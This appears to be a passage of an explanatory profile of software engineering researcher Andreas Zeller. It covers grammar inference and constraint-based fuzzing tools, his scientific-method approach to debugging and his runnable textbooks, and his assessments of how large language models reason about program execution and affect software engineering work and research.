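Both tools can learn only what the samples contain. If no sample includes a negative number, the grammar won't include negative numbers either. Bettscheider and Zeller (2025), in *Inferring Input Grammars from Code with Symbolic Parsing*, therefore used no samples. Their tool, Stalagmite, analyses the program's code to work out which characters would lead the program down each path. Loops and nested calls create an unmanageable number of paths, so Stalagmite follows them for only a few rounds and then assumes that the pattern continues.

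Stalagmite's grammars were 99 to 100 percent accurate for parsers of languages such as JSON, a common data format, and Tiny-C, a miniature version of C. Accuracy here means both the share of generated inputs that the program accepts and the share of valid inputs that the grammar covers. One grammar showed that a JSON parser accepted `{true: infinity,}`, which breaks the JSON standard in three ways.

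The SPECMATE summary had spoken of inferring the input language of "arbitrary programs", but Bettscheider and Zeller expected years of further work before anyone could extract a grammar from any program. Stalagmite works only on parsers built in the way described above, and it cannot handle compilers or binary formats with length fields or checksums. Accuracy figures from different tools are also hard to compare, because most developers of grammar miners choose their own test programs, as *Generating Inputs for Grammar Mining using Dynamic Symbolic Execution* (2025) points out. Zeller has since co-written a study of grammar miners, *How Good are Input Grammar Miners?* (2026).

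### Rules that a grammar cannot express

Length fields are a problem for any grammar, including one written by hand. Take a message that consists of a digit for the length, followed by that many letters:

```
message ::= length payload
length  ::= digit
payload ::= letter | letter payload
```

This grammar produces `3cat`, which is correct, but also `7cat`, because it chooses the digit and the letters independently. With a single digit, one could write a separate rule for each length. Many real formats use a two-byte length field, which would need 65,536 such rules. The simpler solution is to keep the grammar and add a constraint:

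$$\text{int}(\textit{length}) = |\textit{payload}|$$

Dominic Steinhöfel and Zeller introduced ISLa in "Input Invariants" (2022). It was the first fuzzer to combine grammars and constraints in this way. ISLa passes the constraints to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical formulas. Solvers are slow with text, and ISLa proved impractical for complex inputs.

Fandango, a later fuzzer from Zeller's group, uses trial and error instead. It generates a set of inputs from the grammar, keeps those that come closest to meeting the constraints, and varies them by regenerating parts or swapping parts between inputs. It might change `7cat` to `3cat` by replacing the digit, or to `7giraffe` by replacing the letters, both of which meet the constraint. On common grammars, Fandango is about a thousand times faster than ISLa.

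In *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* (2025), Crump, Turcotte and colleagues, including Zeller, found that Fandango also had serious weaknesses. They asked it for tables in CSV, a text format in which every row must have the same number of fields. It produced only tables with a single row or a single column, which meet the constraint trivially. When they required exactly three rows and three columns, it took more than ten seconds to produce one valid table, and with more complex constraints it could take hours or fail.

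Their new version, Fandango-RS, translates the grammar into the programming language Rust, whose compiler turns it into fast machine code. It also treats each constraint as a separate goal, so that progress on one does not hide a lack of progress on another. This made it 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than Fandango. For a subset of C that is still far from the whole language, it generated 877 valid and varied test programs a minute, while the original could not generate any.

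### Network protocols and the missing specification

Testing a mail server is harder than testing a program that reads one file, because each message has to fit what the other side has just sent. In SMTP, the protocol for sending email, the client sends the name of its computer, and the server repeats that name in its greeting. Fuzzers that alter recorded conversations often produce messages that no longer match in this way.

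In *Language-Based Protocol Testing*, Liggesmeyer, Zamudio Amaya and Zeller (2025) extended Fandango to whole conversations. Their grammars label each message with its sender. Fandango generates the messages of one side, reads the replies of the other and checks them against the grammar and the constraints, such as the rule that the two computer names must match. The same grammar can therefore test a client or a server. Liggesmeyer and colleagues tried this on five protocol implementations and report that Fandango can reach more code and find more defects than AFLNet, a fuzzer that alters recorded messages. However, somebody has to write the grammar, and the official documents for internet protocols give many of the rules only in English. A 2026 paper on CISPA's list of Zeller's publications is about deriving protocol specifications from such text.

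Constraints can check a program's results as well as its inputs. *FLAT* (Zhu and Zeller, 2025) lets Python programmers declare that a piece of text must be, say, a web address or a computer name. ISLa then generates suitable inputs, and FLAT checks whether the results have the declared form. In one example, a short function was supposed to extract the computer name from a web address. It returned nothing for `http://w`, one of 50 generated addresses, because it relied on a slash after the name.

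A fuzzer can detect a crash without help, but it cannot determine whether an output is correct unless a programmer specifies what the right result looks like. Testers call this the oracle problem. Zeller (2022), in *Semantics of Software Systems*, his proposal for a second ERC Advanced Grant, called it a decades-old roadblock to automated testing and repair. In 2023, the ERC awarded him €2.5 million for the five-year project, known as S3. According to CORDIS, S3 is meant to infer a program's rules by experimenting with its inputs and outputs, so that software can generate tests, check the results and detect unusual behaviour without a hand-written specification.

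The publications listed for S3 on CORDIS so far include a 2024 overview by Steinhöfel and Zeller of testing with grammars and constraints, and work on controlling what a grammar-based fuzzer generates. In 2025 Zeller also received an ERC Proof of Concept Grant, a smaller award that helps ERC grant holders put their results into practice. CISPA lists the grant without naming the project.

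## What does he teach about debugging, and what does he say about AI that writes code?

In his textbook *Why Programs Fail* (2005, second edition 2009), Zeller treats debugging as a method that students can learn, and explains a failure as the end of a chain of events. A programmer writes a defect into the code. When the program runs that code, a variable may take a wrong value, which Zeller calls an infection of the program state. Later steps use that value to compute more wrong values, until one reaches the output and a user notices a failure. The chain can end early, for instance when the program overwrites a wrong value before it affects the output. A programmer who sees a failure has to follow the chain backwards to the defect.

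One of Zeller's teaching examples is a short Python function that removes the tags from a web page, so that `<b>foo</b>` becomes `foo`. It reads one character at a time. The variable `tag` is true inside a tag, and `quote` is true inside quoted text within a tag, where a `>` does not end the tag. Given `"foo"`, the function returns `foo`. This is a failure because the quotation marks were not part of a tag and should have stayed.

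For such cases Zeller recommended the scientific method in his interview with the IEEE Computer Society: set up a hypothesis, design an experiment, observe, and then refine or reject the hypothesis. The function drops everything inside tags, so a programmer might first suspect that `tag` is true by mistake. To test this, the programmer adds an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition does not hold, and requires `tag` to be false. The program runs to the end, so the hypothesis is wrong. The next suspect is the line that handles quotation marks. An assertion that always fails, placed just before that line, does stop the program, so the function treats the mark as if it were inside a tag. It does so whenever this condition holds:

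```
c == '"' or c == "'" and tag
```

Python evaluates "and" before "or", so the condition holds for a double quotation mark anywhere but for a single one only inside a tag. This defect explains why the single-quoted `'foo'` comes out correctly. After the first character of `"foo"`, the state is already infected because `quote` is true outside a tag and the output is missing a character. Adding parentheses around the two comparisons fixes the defect. Zeller also advised programmers to write down what they thought, tried and observed, or to explain the problem to a rubber duck.

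An older version of the function ignored quotation marks and handled `"foo"` correctly. When applied to the two versions, delta debugging identifies the added line as the cause. Deleting that line removes the failure, but a tag like `<b title=">">` then leaves a stray quotation mark in the output, which is presumably why the programmer added the line. Zeller writes in *Isolating Failure Causes*, a set of lecture slides, that every such cause implies a fix, but not necessarily a correction.

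The slides also include a case where the failure depends on timing rather than on code changes or input. Some programs do several things at once in separate threads, and the computer switches between them at moments that vary from run to run. If two threads edit the same password file, a badly timed switch can wipe out one thread's changes. Zeller used a tool that records and replays the schedule of these switches. In a graphics program with a planted defect of this kind, a working and a failing schedule differed by more than 3.8 billion small shifts in timing, and delta debugging found the one that caused the failure in about 50 tests.

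### Textbooks that run

In June 2012 Zeller announced an online debugging course with Udacity, a Silicon Valley start-up. The course had seven 60-minute units with a quiz every two to four minutes, and participants built their own debugging tools in Python.

His later textbooks are free online. He wrote *The Fuzzing Book* (2019) with Rahul Gopinath, Marcel Böhme, Gordon Fraser and Christian Holler, and followed it with *The Debugging Book* (2021). Both consist of Jupyter notebooks, which mix text with code that readers can edit and run on the page. One chapter of *The Debugging Book* creates a small project with eight versions of the tag-removing function. The reader finds the first faulty version in three tests by repeatedly testing the middle one of those remaining. A few more lines of code run delta debugging on the difference between two versions.

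In his 2018 keynote, Zeller complained that readers of a scientific paper have to rebuild everything it describes. He proposed publishing the tool and the paper together as a notebook, with the core of the method in a small program that others can examine, teach and reuse. He even asked why anyone still needed the paper. A year later, *The Fuzzing Book* applied this approach to a whole field. Large prototypes are still needed, because a small program shows how a method works but not whether it can handle something the size of GCC.

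There is some evidence that the books work. According to Saarland University's *ACM SIGSOFT Influential Educator Award for Andreas Zeller* (2025), Zeller keeps updating them, and they include videos in which he programs and explains his thinking. Because of the books, he now uses his lectures largely to discuss questions from his students' own projects. The award shows that colleagues value the books, but the university gave no reader numbers or comparison of how well students debug with and without them. Zeller said in 2026 that the essential skills of debugging are still hardly taught.

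### "Do not hold your breath"

In early 2025, Abhik Roychoudhury and Zeller answered the title question of *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?* in its subtitle, "Do not hold your breath". Roychoudhury is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore who also advises SonarSource, which makes code analysis tools. The two were writing about large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text and code that can write both.

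They began by saying that software engineers do much more than write new code, and that at least half of the effort goes into maintaining and understanding existing software. They gave no source for this figure, and in 2026 Zeller said "up to 50%" for debugging and maintenance. Whatever the share, maintenance work protects jobs only if AI is worse at it than at writing new code.

That is less likely now than it was in early 2025, because coding agents have improved greatly. A coding agent is an LLM that can run programs and tools and act on the results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted did not rise. Reverts are a rough measure, since developers often fix a faulty change with another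 change instead of undoing it. Zeller's 2005 method for tracing fixes would catch some of those fixes.

On the other hand, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work as a research group in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. These were not maintenance tasks, but the results suggest that a model can do much of a job and still be some way from replacing the person who does it. The forecast in the subtitle has held so far, though the share of maintenance does little to explain why.

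### Code as text and code in motion

Roychoudhury and Zeller argued mainly that LLMs learn from code as text, but what a program does depends on its input and becomes visible only when it runs. They considered LLMs "thoroughly limited" at reasoning about executions. They doubted that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a long chain of thought before answering, showed otherwise.

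Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) tested this ability directly in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*. They gave models the code and input of 371 Python and C++ programs and asked them to predict what would happen without running anything. One program counts certain stretches of a string of zeros and ones. The short version of the task takes 5 rounds of a loop, and the long version takes 1,002. In two further questions, the models had to give the values of the variables partway through the long run and just after the loop. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two of the models, with reasoning on and with it off or at a minimum.

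| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol, on | GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on | DeepSeek V4 Pro, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, short run | 93.0 | 46.2 | 91.5 | 19.2 |
| Output, long run | 77.0 | 32.9 | 71.0 | 14.5 |
| Variables inside the loop | 65.5 | 7.8 | 52.8 | 0.2 |
| Variables after the loop | 63.5 | 12.6 | 39.8 | 0.5 |

Reasoning helped far more than Roychoudhury and Zeller expected. The evidence supports their doubts better for long runs and for what happens inside a program, where debugging takes place. On a complicated routine from a library for analysing networks, the best model answered 6 of 120 questions and the others none, although one routine cannot represent all library code. The harder questions also differ from the easy ones in more than length, so we can't tell from the gaps in scores exactly what makes them difficult for the models.

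An agent can avoid much of this difficulty by running the program. Roychoudhury and Zeller allowed for this, writing that tasks involving program behaviour would need analysis tools, typically in the form of agents, as well as observed executions and input from people. Their claim was about LLMs "by themselves", so better agents do not refute it. But a claim that narrow cannot support a forecast about jobs, because companies now give their LLMs tools.

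Running a program shows only what it does on one input, but a maintainer often needs to know what it could do on any input. Roychoudhury and Zeller pointed out that many such questions take exponential time to answer or are undecidable, "regardless of the machinery one throws at them". They are right about undecidability, since no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will end. But human engineers have no general method for this either, so undecidability gives them no advantage over AI.

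The point about exponential time is now weaker. A program with $n$ independent yes-or-no branches has $2^n$ possible paths, or more than a billion when $n$ is 30. Testing tools avoid trying every path by turning the question into a logical formula and checking whether any values make it true. A standard form of this problem is 3-SAT, in which each condition involves three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that, for some constant $\delta > 0$, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with $n$ variables in fewer than $2^{\delta n}$ steps. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The exponent in the new running time, $2^{o(n)}$, grows more slowly than $n$.

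Roychoudhury and Zeller did not say which problems they had in mind. If they thought a problem needed exponential time only because of this hypothesis, they no longer have that reason to think so. Other problems provably need exponential time, however fast 3-SAT can be solved. The new algorithms do not make 3-SAT easy, and it is still unknown whether any algorithm can solve it in time that grows only as a power of $n$.

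### Models trained on executions

As a remedy, Roychoudhury and Zeller suggested training a separate model for each program on records of its runs, with a generator supplying varied inputs. The records would show, for instance, which branches the program took, which functions it reached and what values its variables had. A programmer could then ask the model questions such as "What input do I need to reach this function?" and check each answer by running the program.

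They cited an early version of this idea from Zeller's group. *Learning Program Behavioral Models from Synthesized Input-Output Pairs* (Mammadov, Klakow and colleagues, 2024) presents Modelizer, which learns only from a program's inputs and outputs. For a program that converts Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text, into HTML, Modelizer generates up to a million Markdown texts from a grammar and has the program convert them. It then trains a small neural network to translate the Markdown into HTML. The network can also learn the reverse, predicting an input that would lead to a given output.

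The table gives the share of exactly correct predictions by the best model for each task. For the last column, Mammadov and colleagues trained the models further on ten real examples.

| Translation | Generated test inputs | Real inputs | Real inputs after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown to HTML | 98.7% | 51.7% | 90.6% |
| HTML to Markdown | 99.3% | 55.8% | 93.3% |
| SQL to KQL (database queries) | 99.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% |
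| LaTeX to AsciiMath (formulas) | 99.8% | 0% | 35.7% |
| MathML to LaTeX (formulas) | 93.3% | 0% | 3.0% |

The models did badly on real inputs because those inputs differed from the generated ones. The longest generated MathML formula had 159 tokens, while the longest real one had 1,038. Real formulas also used notation that the grammar lacked. Ten examples fixed most of the problem for web pages and queries, but not for formulas. All the programs were text converters, and Roychoudhury and Zeller acknowledged that nobody knew how far the approach would scale.

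Others have trained general models on executions. Meta's Code World Model learned from line-by-line records of Python programs running. According to *CWM* (2025), it correctly predicts the output of short functions 88 percent of the time when it writes out the run step by step, and 94 percent when it reasons in ordinary language, which takes more than twice as much text. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) extends the idea to debugger commands, so the model predicts the program's state at the next breakpoint.

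Two findings limit what this offers for maintenance. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, found that text strings caused 73 percent of the Code World Model's wrong predictions on a standard test, although they made up only 46 percent of the outputs. The model reads text in chunks, and the same characters can fall into different chunks depending on their neighbours, so it may miss a separator. Chen and colleagues report that adding execution records to the training of a smaller version of the model raised its score at predicting outputs from 44.6 to 73.9 percent. However, its score on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, went from 18.6 to 18.4 percent, so learning what programs do did not make the model better at repairing them in that experiment. Roychoudhury and Zeller instead proposed that a model of a single program work alongside an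 LLM that writes the repair.

### Responsibility and research in 2026

In March 2026, the IEEE Computer Society asked Zeller whether AI-assisted coding would make program analysis more or less important. He replied that people would still take responsibility for the finished product, however capable the agents became. Somebody has to specify what the code should do and check that it does it. A developer may leave this to an agent, but "it is your head that is at stake". Automated testing and analysis tools, which other people take responsibility for, would help developers decide whether to release the code.

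Unlike the 2025 argument, this one does not depend on what AI cannot do, so better models don't weaken it. It also supports fewer conclusions about employment, since one engineer could be responsible for the work of many agents. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of proposed changes per developer doubled, which also doubled the amount people had to review unless they left some of the reviewing to software.

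A month later, in his Mills Award talk, *Should Computer Scientists Experiment Less?* (2026), Zeller applied a similar idea to software engineering research. It is now nearly impossible to present a new idea at the field's leading conference without a strong experimental evaluation. He argued that this requirement began as a quality filter but has become a competition for better benchmark numbers. He expects that AI agents will soon design and run such experiments, and write and review the papers too. In his view, researchers should leave this work to the agents and value creativity, abstraction and normativity (judging how things ought to be).

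The title reverses that of Tichy's *Should Computer Scientists Experiment More?* (1998), which warned that without experiments computer science could dry up and become an auxiliary discipline. Tichy reported that among papers the ACM published in 1993 whose claims needed an experimental test, 40 percent had none. The figure was 50 percent in software journals and 15 percent in a journal of optical engineering. He recommended benchmarks as a cheap and fair way to compare ideas, but warned that researchers must keep changing them, or people will tune their methods to the test. He wanted a better balance between theory and experiment, and expected that good conceptual papers would still get published.

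Zeller complains that the balance has since tipped the other way, and others share his concern. A commentary in Communications of the ACM had already called it "essentially impossible" to publish a new idea in the top venues without a quantitative study. In *Adversarial Benchmarking* (2026), Böhme, Zeller's co-author on *The Fuzzing Book*, described growing doubts about benchmarks. Zeller's own criticism predates coding agents. In the 2018 keynote, he mocked a recipe for getting papers accepted: take something as simple as a napkin and keep adding to it, including machine learning, until it is 2 percent more precise. Reviewers who don't understand the approach, he said, will still understand the improvement. He wondered whether a conference would still accept something as simple as delta debugging.

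The evidence for his division of labour is mixed. In Epoch AI's tests, models given research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These results support his view on creativity, but they are also a reason not to leave experiments to agents yet. The talk's abstract calls the abilities researchers should value "unique human capabilities", which is too strong, because Anthropic reported that one of its models found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm without human input.

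By May 2026, Zeller expected far more from AI than he had a year earlier. In his keynote *The power of experimentation* (2026), he still argued that LLMs learn only by observation, that the supply of code to learn from is limited, and that LLMs do not excel at working out what code will do when it runs. His remedy was still to learn from executions. But he now described future systems that would experiment with a program on a massive scale, changing its inputs and its code to learn how it behaves. He said such "super coders" may become far more competent than the most experienced programmers. For example, they could be asked whether any input gets past a program's authorisation check, and which one. To answer, they would still need a specification of who is allowed to do what.
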